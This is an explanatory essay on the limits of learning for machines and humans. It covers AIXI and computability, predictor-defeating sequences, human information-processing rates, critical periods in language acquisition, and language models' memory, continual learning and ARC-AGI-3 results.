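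AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. It evaluates each action it could take by computing the observations and rewards that might follow, the actions it could take next, and so on. It gives more weight to futures produced by environments that better fit its experience so far, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) claims that AIXI "would be able to learn any learnable task".

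That claim is too strong if it means that AIXI will eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that later work refuted this conjecture by showing that AIXI can fail if its starting weights are bad. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it guesses, an agent sees only the results of what it does. Someone convinced that all mushrooms are poisonous will never eat one, and so will never learn that some are safe. Adding exploration helps, as in Thompson sampling, where the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

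In *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, place "Universal AI" at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence. They warn that even AI far above human level would not be omnipotent.

Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor, because no program can compute its predictions exactly. A program can produce a series of estimates that settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that exact AIXI, as originally defined, can't be approximated even in this sense. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same value, improving the estimates never settles whether the values are equal or just very close. Such an approximation becomes possible if the agent accepts any action that is almost as good as the best and the definition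 is also changed to handle an endless future differently.

Sterkenburg argues that such estimates don't make a predictor universal. Making a prediction requires stopping the calculation and using the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which can't learn every computable pattern.

### Building a sequence that defeats a predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a short version of the argument, which constructs a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong:

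1. Take any program that reads a finite string of bits and guesses the next one.
2. Run it on the empty string and write down the opposite of its guess.
3. Run it on the string written so far, and add the opposite of its new guess.
4. Repeat step 3 forever.

Suppose the predictor always guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie:

| String so far | Guess | Bit added |
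|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor is wrong every time, although another program could easily predict the sequence 10101…. The four steps are a program, so the sequence is computable, and its shortest program is at most slightly longer than the predictor's. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help the predictor, because the next bit can always be one to which it assigns a probability of at most one half.

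Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, so a faster computer would not solve the problem. Modifying the predictor to handle the troublesome sequence would not help either, because the same four steps would produce another sequence that defeats the modified predictor. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids this problem only because no program can carry out step 2 on it.

A single sequence that a system can't learn to predict is enough to refute the claim that it can learn everything, even if the sequence is contrived to make that particular system fail. But the proof doesn't show how serious the limit is in practice, because a predictor might fail only on sequences that nobody would ever come across.

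The proof also assumes that the predictor receives only the sequence. If someone gives the predictor from the table the hint that the bits alternate, and it can use the hint, it will predict them all correctly. Outside help can fix any particular failure in this way. But a predictor combined with a fixed hint is also a computable predictor, so some sequence defeats it too.

Legg also shows that for any number n, some computable predictor eventually learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can produce. But any such predictor must contain roughly n bits of information or more, so a short program can't learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

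A short program can still learn some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 will eventually predict every remaining bit of any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if the sequence begins with a million random bits. Slightly more complex programs can learn any repeating string, however long. A computable predictor can therefore learn infinitely many sequences, with no limit on their complexity, and still miss some that are quite simple.

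### How much memory would it take?

Real systems also have limited memory. Storing an arbitrary rule about the oatmeal takes 8 bits, one for each kind of bowl, and every extra yes/no feature doubles this. A medical questionnaire with 50 yes/no questions has 2^50 (about 1.1 × 10^15) possible sets of answers, so storing an arbitrary rule about which patients need treatment takes that many bits, or roughly 140 terabytes. A system that saw a million new sets of answers every second would need almost 36 years to see them all.

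Compression can't solve this in general. There are 2^(2^50) possible rules, and a system that can store any of them needs a different memory state for each one, which takes 2^50 bits. Some rules have much shorter descriptions, but fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. With 300 questions, the table would need about 2 × 10^90 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

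The rules that people care about are rarely like this. "Treat anyone who answers yes to at least five questions" covers all 2^50 cases in one line, just as a few hundred bits are enough to specify multiplication. So limited memory prevents a system from learning every possible rule, but not from learning a great many useful ones. More memory raises the limit. A machine with 140 terabytes could store any one rule for the questionnaire, but not every possible pair of rules.

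### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

Since no real system can learn everything, it makes sense to ask which tasks a general intelligence must handle. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until one specifies a family of tasks, a task distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance, and a resource budget (limits on computation, memory, practice, time and tool use).

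Majumdar then lists nine conditions that an AGI must meet relative to these choices. The breadth condition requires the system to reach a set score on most tasks from the distribution, for example at least 95%. Other conditions require it to adapt to a task with limited practice and to benefit from experience with earlier tasks.

Majumdar shows that generality is relative by taking one task that a system does well and another that it does badly. The system can pass if only the easy task comes up and fail if only the hard one does. This is correct but not very surprising, because the definition already refers to a task distribution, and a distribution with only one task hardly tests generality. The practical point is still sound. A doctor who can treat 99% of patients in a village may struggle in a hospital for tropical diseases, although her abilities are the same in both places. Legg and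 Hutter's universal intelligence also depends on a choice of weights, since these vary with the reference machine.

Majumdar also argues that no notion of general learning is independent of the task distribution, but supports this with the version of the no-free-lunch theorem that averages over all problems equally, so the argument has the weakness that Sterkenburg and Grünwald identified. Majumdar's result about finite lists of tasks is more solid. A system's lowest average score across all possible distributions over such a list equals its score on its worst task, because a distribution could consist of that task alone. Requiring competence under every distribution therefore means requiring competence at every task.

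Majumdar claims that AGI is fragile because "arbitrarily small perturbations of the task distribution" can make a system lose that status. The proof takes a task that the system fails and makes it slightly more common. But suppose the system currently succeeds at every task that comes up, and the breadth condition allows failure on 5% of tasks. If the failed task now makes up 1% of the total, the system still passes. It loses its status only when the failed task makes up more than 5%.

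The theorem does include this restriction, since it requires the shift to be larger than the tolerated failure rate. But Majumdar then concludes that arbitrarily small shifts are enough, which doesn't follow. Under Majumdar's distance measure, a shift can't raise the failure rate by more than its own size. So a system that fails 2% of the time, with a tolerance of 5%, stays within tolerance under any shift of less than three percentage points. Only a system already at the limit can lose its status through an arbitrarily small shift.

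A related theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. Majumdar argues that if some change to the tasks hurts performance on any of them, the system fails the robustness condition. That holds only if the condition allows no failures. For example, if a change hurts performance on 1% of tasks and the condition allows 5%, the system still passes.

### Which kinds of unlimited learning remain possible?

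If unlimited learning means being able to learn everything, no computable system has it. Even with unlimited time and memory, such a system can't learn every computable pattern from data alone, and with finite memory it can't even store every possible rule. Only systems that no computer could imitate, such as Solomonoff's ideal predictor, could have unlimited learning in this sense. Someone who believes that the human mind is such a system could deny that this limit applies to humans, but would have to argue for that belief separately.

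Legg's result rules out a fixed program that learns from data alone and has no fixed ceiling, if that means it could eventually learn all patterns up to any level of complexity. "No fixed ceiling" can also mean only that a system can always learn something more, which the theorems leave open as long as memory can keep growing. A program that can learn repeating strings of any length has no ceiling in this weaker sense, although few people would call it intelligent.

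None of these results counts against learning that never stops. A system can keep learning new things even if there are some it can never learn. Even Solomonoff's predictor, which learns every computable pattern, never reaches a point where it can safely stop taking in new data.

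## Is human learning unlimited?

No computable learner can learn every pattern from data alone, but that result doesn't identify any subject that people are unable to learn. David Deutsch thinks no such subject exists. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his view that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". A universal explainer can, in principle, understand anything that any other being could understand. Deutsch doesn't claim that people will achieve everything they are capable of. He told the investor Naval Ravikant in *David Deutsch* (2023) that people might miss a solution "right under our nose", or destroy themselves first.

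### Deutsch's argument and Patel's objections

Deutsch explained his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*. Half of the argument is about hardware:

1. The brain can run any computer program, given enough time and memory.
2. Some people suppose that love or mathematical insight needs special hardware. But any such part of the brain affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals and chemical changes could replace it.
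3. The only limits that hardware places on thought are therefore speed and memory.
4. Technology can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

This proves less than it seems to, because a laptop can also run any program, given enough time and memory, but can't produce explanations without the right one. Deutsch would probably agree, since he guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. On his view, apes and humans differ mainly in software, so his argument depends mostly on its other half.

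That half is about whether the human mind's program prevents it from understanding some explanations. According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that it does. Rees reasons that apes can't understand quantum mechanics, so perhaps extraterrestrials understand something humans never could. Deutsch replies that anyone who calls a problem insoluble has to explain why. Without an explanation, the claim is no better than the suggestion that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago, which Patel couldn't disprove either. Mathematicians have met this standard by proving that some propositions are undecidable. Deutsch adds that even if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could compute, physicists could still call it f and study its properties. They couldn't make some predictions, but they could still understand the law.

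Deutsch is right that just saying "maybe we can't" is a weak argument. But the lack of a good explanation for a limit doesn't show that there is no limit, and the claim that people can explain everything needs support too. Rees also has some evidence, because every other known species has limits to what it can understand. Deutsch's answer is that other animals have no creativity at all, so their minds aren't lesser versions of ours.

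Patel challenges this with the example of a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it. If a cat can have a limited kind of creativity, human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch attributes the cat's success to a sophisticated program in its genes, like the one that lets a wolf run between trees it has never seen. He says another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. Deutsch's explanation may be true, but it's hard to test, because one can explain almost any clever act by an animal this way afterward.

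Patel also cites a survey in which 21–24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch says that, apart from people with brain defects, they could in principle have come up with the theory of quantum computing, but they would have to learn a great deal of unfamiliar culture first, and they may not want to. He compares them to his acquaintance Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

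Patel doubts that so many people would choose poor test results and badly paid work. He adds that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggests that some unknown factor could cause the correlation, such as parents unconsciously responding to a trait that both twins have. Patel finds it odd that adoptive parents would respond so reliably to a trait that researchers haven't found.

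Patel makes the stronger case in this exchange, but the evidence from twins doesn't refute universality. Deutsch already accepts limits of speed and memory. He could concede that people inherit different amounts of both and still hold that a slow learner would eventually learn the same things. But that may take longer than a human life.

Thomas, whose definition of AGI builds on Deutsch's ideas, specifies what makes the creation of knowledge unbounded. An unbounded learner can change the set of hypotheses it can consider, as people did when they first suggested that invisible organisms cause disease. A pocket calculator, by contrast, has a fixed set of procedures that no amount of use enlarges. Thomas presents these definitions as conventions rather than empirical claims, so they make Deutsch's idea more precise but don't provide evidence that it is true of people.

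### Are some problems closed to the human mind?

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can make progress on, from mysteries, which lie beyond human abilities. A rat can learn many mazes, but it can't learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime. Humans are animals too, so Chomsky expects them to have limits too. He thinks these limits come with human strengths. The inborn structure that lets children learn a language from a few years of patchy speech also makes some conceivable languages impossible to learn in the same way.

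The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued similarly in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if inborn structure determines which concepts and hypotheses the mind can form, there may be truths it cannot conceive of.

Colin McGinn, another philosopher, applied the idea to consciousness in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. He thinks humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People can examine their experiences through introspection and their neurons through brain scans and microscopes, but neither method provides a concept that links the two. McGinn doesn't think the link is supernatural, and a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

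McGinn at least offers what Deutsch asks for, a reason why a problem should be insoluble. One can doubt that reason, because concepts can go well beyond observation. Physicists, for example, have formed concepts of fields and quantum states, which nobody perceives. McGinn replies that people introduce such concepts to explain physical observations, and that explaining observations of the brain would only ever require more physical concepts. His claim about the brain is a prediction about future science, and nobody knows whether it will hold.

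Daniel Dennett replied to all three in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey isn't baffled by questions about democracy, because it can't understand them, whereas humans do understand the questions they supposedly can't answer. Language also lets humans understand an endless variety of new sentences, as Chomsky himself emphasised. It would be strange if people could understand the question and every sentence of the answer, but not the answer as a whole.

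That is a good reason to distrust comparisons with rats and monkeys, but it doesn't rule out closure. Many people have followed a proof line by line without grasping why the theorem is true. And if some questions are beyond human minds, people may be unable even to ask them. But no one has established a case of closure.

### How much can one person take in?

Memory experiments provide estimates of how much a person can learn in a lifetime, though they can't show whether an idea is unthinkable. The psychologist Thomas Landauer published one such estimate in 1986, which *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) summarises. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. They took tests minutes to days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. To correct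 for guessing, many of the comparisons subtracted the scores of people who hadn't seen the material. Landauer then divided the amount remembered by the time spent memorising.

People remembered about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, and notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

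People's good memory for pictures does not rule out such a low figure. The psychologist Lionel Standing and two colleagues showed people 2,560 photographs once each, for 5 or 10 seconds. Participants later picked the familiar photograph from a pair about 90% of the time, even after an average delay of a day and a half. A choice between two pictures can provide at most one bit of information about what someone remembers, so even a perfect score would demonstrate only 2,560 bits of memory. Recognising a photograph takes far less information than redrawing it, although people may well have stored more than the test could detect.

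In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate how fast people process information. They count the different outcomes a person could produce or remember in a given time and convert this number to bits. For example, a Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Competitors who solve the cube blindfolded have to take in all of those bits before they start.

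| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

The typist presses ten keys a second. Each character counts as about one bit because English is predictable, and typists are much slower when they copy random letters. Some other activities are faster, such as reading at 28–45 bits per second and recognising objects at 30–50. Zheng and Meister's headline figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a typical order of magnitude, not a sharp limit. It is still far below the roughly 10^9 bits per second that the senses gather.

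Suppose someone took in 10 bits per second for 16 waking hours a day over 80 years:

10 bits × 3,600 seconds × 16 hours × 365 days × 80 years ≈ 1.7 × 10^10 bits

That is about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Zheng and Meister calculate just under 4 gigabytes for a person who lives to 100 and never sleeps. Over the 80 years, Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second gives about 0.4 gigabytes, and 50 bits per second gives about 10.

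The 2 gigabytes is an estimate of how much information a person could take in by working at this speed every waking second. People remember less than that, since they forget things and nobody memorises cards for 16 hours a day. The estimate leaves out inherited information, but Zheng and Meister calculate that the whole human genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes.

The rate also depends on the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only differences that change the outcome. It matters which key a typist presses, but not how hard, so Zheng and Meister ignore the force of each keystroke. They would have to include it for a pianist.

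People might also absorb information without noticing. Zheng and Meister consider kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this new range takes only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. The calculation shows that this simple kind of unconscious learning needs very little information, but not that the same is true of learning to recognise faces or keep one's balance. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could conceivably exceed the 10-bit limit.

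Storage doesn't seem to limit human learning. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each can store 5 bits, they could hold about 50 terabytes, thousands of times more than a person could take in over 80 years at 10 bits per second. Time is the tighter constraint. Learning an arbitrary rule for a medical questionnaire with 33 yes/no questions takes 2^33 bits, about half of what a person could take in over those 80 years. With 34 questions, a lifetime is slightly too short.

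The number of bits in a piece of knowledge is a poor measure of how useful it is or how hard it is to learn. At 10 bits per second, the 667 bits that specify how to multiply numbers of any length would take just over a minute to absorb. Children take years to learn multiplication, but they can then multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before. So the 2-gigabyte figure is evidence that one person couldn't learn everything, but it doesn't show that any single subject is impossible to learn.

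It also raises a problem for Deutsch's claim that technology can extend human memory and speed. Elon Musk hopes that brain implants will let people communicate with computers much faster. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, no faster than over a telephone. This prediction is an extrapolation. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that the existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed equipment. But if the prediction is right, connecting a brain to a huge memory won't be enough, and engineers would also have to speed up thinking itself.

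### Does learning slow down with age?

Adults who learn a new language often keep an accent and make grammatical mistakes that people who started as children don't. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, in *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018), tried to find out when the ability to learn grammar declines. They posted an online grammar quiz that guessed people's native language and dialect, and it spread widely on social media. After exclusions, they had data from 669,498 people, including native speakers.

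They needed so many people because final results can be misleading about learning ability. Suppose it takes 10 years to master a language, and the ability to learn collapses at 15. Someone who starts at 6 gets only nine good years. Final results would then begin to fall for anyone who started after the age of 5, although nobody's learning had slowed before 15. To separate these effects, Hartshorne and colleagues used a model of learning. While the learning rate is constant, the model is:

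g = 1 − e^(−E r t)

- g is grammatical proficiency, where 1 is complete mastery.
- t is the number of years since the person first encountered English.
- r is the learning rate.
- E allows for how much English the person hears and reads.

If a person's learning rate is constant, each year of learning removes the same fraction of what is left to learn. Hartshorne and colleagues let the rate decline from any age and at any speed. In the model that best fit the data, the rate stays constant until age 17.4 and then falls steadily. This model explains about 89% of the variation in the performance curves, compared with 66% for a model in which the rate never changes.

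People had to start learning a language by about age 10 to 12 to reach the level of a native speaker. Those who started later ran out of time before their learning slowed. But their learning didn't stop, and immersion learners who began in their late twenties eventually did better than the study's youngest native speakers, who were about seven. Even native speakers kept improving until around 30.

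Researchers dispute whether there is a critical period for learning a language. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, reanalysed two earlier datasets and concluded that no critical period governs how language learning changes with age. He also showed that measuring the effect of starting age precisely takes thousands of people. The later study had that many, but it compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they aged. According to *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* (2020), the result also depends on the comparison group, because more late learners fall within the native range when the native speakers come from more varied backgrounds. On one task, a varied group of native speakers scored between 73 and 100, while a more educated group scored between 83 and 100.

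Nobody knows why learning slows. Joshua Tenenbaum told MIT News that the cause might be biological, but might also be social, since many people leave home or start full-time work at around 18. If the cause is social, the decline isn't evidence of a fixed limit in the brain. Even a biological cause wouldn't mean that adults can't learn, because the study found only slower learning and a lower final level. Hall could still learn Mandarin, but he might never speak it like someone who grew up with it.

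### Is human generality an illusion?

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that two leading AI researchers argued publicly in December 2025 about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". For example, he said humans are terrible at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore enough possible moves.

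This prompted Hassabis to reply on X that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, and that brains could in theory learn anything computable. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he thought LeCun had missed how impressive it is that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, along with science and the 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered in February 2026 that they weren't confusing the two, because they think humans have neither. They argue that people define generality by what humans can do, then use humans as the model of it. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, seems good at chess only because other humans are so bad at it, and programmers can easily write software that beats him. They think evolution made people excellent at learning the kinds of things that mattered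 for survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

The chess example is weaker than it looks. LeCun attributes humans' poor play to a lack of speed and memory, limits that Deutsch already accepts. The example does show that practice alone won't raise a person to the level of a good chess program, but humans wrote those programs, and it doesn't show that anything about chess is beyond human understanding.

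LeCun has given a better example, a device that shuffles the million or so fibres of the optic nerve according to a fixed rule. The shuffling loses no information, so a learner with no built-in assumptions would see as well as before once it had adapted. LeCun thinks a person would never adapt, because the visual cortex mostly connects points that are close together in the image. If he is right, human learning depends heavily on sensory input arriving in a familiar form.

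Hassabis's claim also goes too far if he means learning from data alone. No computable learner can always find the right program from data, even if it can run any program. Deutsch faces the same problem because he thinks the mind is a program, although he denies that explaining the world amounts to predicting sequences.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to ignore practical limits. Hassabis ignores them, while Goldfeder and colleagues take them into account. Both sides accept that real people specialise, but they disagree about whether a system that must specialise can still be called general.

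### What one person can learn and what a civilisation can

Hassabis's examples, such as the 747, are achievements of many people over many generations. No individual could have produced a 747 from scratch, or even read everything its designers relied on. At one bit per character, a 100,000-word book contains about 500,000 bits. At 10 bits per second, a person who did nothing but read could read about 34,000 such books in the 80 years. Reading a million books would take about 30 lifetimes.

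Writing lets people keep more knowledge than any one of them could learn, and instruments let them detect things their senses can't. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals do and humans can't do well, but submarine crews can do it with sonar. Someone with a shuffled optic nerve could use a computer to unshuffle the signals, as long as engineers had worked out how they were shuffled. Dennett later argued that groups can also divide understanding among their members, as in large physics experiments where nobody understands every part in detail.

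A civilisation is therefore much less limited by time and memory than a single person. But it may still be subject to cognitive closure. If no human mind can form some concept, a million of them together can't either, unless they build or meet a mind that can. Even then, they might not understand that mind's explanations.

Civilisations may also have limits. Patel pointed out to Deutsch that if only a finite amount of matter is within reach, it can carry out only a finite amount of computation. Deutsch guessed that there is no such limit, but said that his view wouldn't change if there were. A limit set by the universe is different from one built into human minds, and people would still choose which ideas to fill the available space with. This argument supports the claim that no subject is closed to people, but under such a limit they could not go on accumulating knowledge forever.

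Deutsch's argument depends on civilisation, because it relies on technology to overcome the limits of the brain. A prehistoric hunter had no such technology and no writing. Thomas counts prehistoric people as generally intelligent, so "unbounded" can only describe what they could have learned with far more time and with tools that their descendants took thousands of years to invent, not how much one of them could have learned in a lifetime.

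## Must a general intelligence keep learning from the world?

Some writers think a general intelligence must keep learning from the world around it for as long as it is active, and Wang's definition roughly implies this. A prehistoric hunter learned in this way, finding out something new most days, such as where the deer had moved or which ford had flooded.

This requirement has two parts, to keep learning and to learn from the world, and a system can meet one without the other. A program that keeps improving by playing chess against itself takes in nothing from outside the game. A language model trained on much of the internet and then frozen has learned from the world, but seems to have stopped learning. Whether it has stopped depends on what counts as learning.

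### What a language model can learn after training

A language model is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. Developers usually train the model further on good answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. They then stop changing the parameters and serve the same model to everyone. Users' corrections don't change the parameters, so the model can repeat a mistake that thousands of people have already corrected.

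The model can, however, use any information in its current input. If a user writes that in an invented language "mip" means spoon and the ending "-ko" makes a noun plural, the model can translate "spoons" as "mipko", although nobody trained it on this language. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts only while the information remains in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call long context windows an inefficient and expensive workaround for missing long-term memory. They think these windows fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information.

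Stored notes last longer. Software around the model can save them to a file, search them later and put the relevant ones back into the context. An assistant could remember a user's nut allergy for years this way without any change to its parameters. *Continual Learning*, an essay on Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, argues that this is memory but not continual learning, which also requires a system to improve through experience. For example, a home robot might have a perfect record of which plants it watered last week and still be no better at judging when a plant needs water.

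The line between memory and learning is less clear when the notes contain methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that play unfamiliar games and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Such a file can add to a system's abilities as well as its knowledge. But the model has to read the file again each time, and some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to write down well enough for a beginner to succeed at the first attempt.

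Changing a model's parameters could make a skill permanent without using any of the context window. Some systems already change their parameters for short periods. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes test-time training, in which a model trains on an individual puzzle while solving it. The training only has to help with that puzzle, so damage to the model's other abilities doesn't matter much.

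Lasting changes are harder because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involved adding one, such as 1 + 4, and then on sums that involved adding two. The network soon lost the sums it had learned first, whereas children don't usually forget how to add one when they learn to add two. The network stored both sets in the same parameters, and the second round of training corrected only errors on the new sums, so nothing counteracted the damage to the old ones.

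Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, although this takes more computation as the old examples accumulate. They can also leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest as a possible form of long-term memory. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study material about a passage and then train on it. After practising writing useful material, the model correctly answered 47% of questions about passages that were no longer in its context, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But it still forgot earlier passages as it studied later ones.

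### A score of zero for long-term memory

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's work on fluid and crystallised intelligence and underlies most major IQ tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as an AGI.

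| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to acquire and keep new information from recent experience. An ordinary colleague could answer the sample questions, such as what someone they met yesterday was called or how a draft novel they read that day ended. Retrieval is a separate ability: how fluently and accurately a system uses what it already knows. GPT-5 lost points on retrieval for making things up.

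These scores are out of date, as OpenAI has released many models since GPT-5. By early 2026, Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, if it had suitable software around it. He doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability, and he thought models were still worse than almost all humans at learning from experience that went beyond about a week of context.

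The total can also hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that equal weights would let a system that retains nothing between sessions score as much as 90%, and asks whether such a system can be generally intelligent at all. This is a fair criticism of the total as a measure of how close a system is to AGI, but not of the definition, because a system that scores 90% still doesn't qualify.

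*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results using averages in which strengths can't make up for weaknesses. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a single score near zero pulls the result down. GPT-5's working memory score, for example, falls from 43.8 out of 100 to 1.9 because the model scored zero on the auditory part.

Hendrycks and colleagues make lasting learning a necessary condition for AGI, but they require only as much of it as a well-educated adult has. Their definition doesn't require that learning never slow down or stop.

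### Are fixed skills enough?

Many critics of language models argue that no collection of skills, however large, amounts to general intelligence. A system with fixed skills can do only what its training prepared it for, and new situations keep arising that nobody prepared for. A tax adviser who had memorised every rule up to 2025 but couldn't learn new ones would be excellent for a while, then become steadily less useful. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition supports this argument.

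In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) adds that models can't change their own structure. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, remains a transformer even if a decision tree would solve the problem better. But people don't grow a new kind of brain for each problem either. They use tools, and a model can too, by writing a decision tree as a program and running it.

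A better reply to the critics is that fixed parameters don't imply fixed skills. The model that translated "spoons" as "mipko" had the same parameters before and after it learned the word. Training gave it a general procedure for using whatever is in its context, and that procedure can produce behaviour that nobody trained. Similarly, a chess player doesn't need a permanent change in her brain to analyse each new position.

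How strong this reply is depends on how well models learn things that differ from their training data. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* takes the middle position that training gives models a lot of crystallised intelligence, but that their fluid intelligence is much weaker than that of people who are equally skilled at familiar tasks. The essay treats the two as ends of a continuum, so a model could have some of both. The question is then how much models can learn in a new situation, which researchers can test.

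### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released such a test in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test as a set of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, not even about how to win. They press a key or click on a cell, see what changes, and must work out the rules and the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so factual knowledge helps little.

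The score rewards players for needing few actions. For each level that a system completes, it is:

(h / a)²

- h is the number of actions that a fairly good human player needed.
- a is the number of actions that the system needed.

If the human needed 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system gets 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the human, and later levels count for more.

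A system that tries things at random therefore scores almost nothing. But only moves in the game count as actions, so there is no limit on how long a system can think between moves.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games applies to people as a group, and many individuals failed at some of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed it.

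When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

A model's score depends heavily on what the software around it preserves between moves. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give results for two setups:

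| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard setup, 81.2%.

These models usually reason privately at length before they reply. In the standard setup, the software discards that reasoning after each move, so the model keeps only the notes in its visible reply and has to reconstruct the rest. It is like a doctor who takes over a patient every few minutes with only the previous doctor's notes. She may know that he ordered a blood test but not which diseases he had already ruled out, or why. The other setup preserves the private reasoning and compresses it when the record gets too long, instead of cutting it off.

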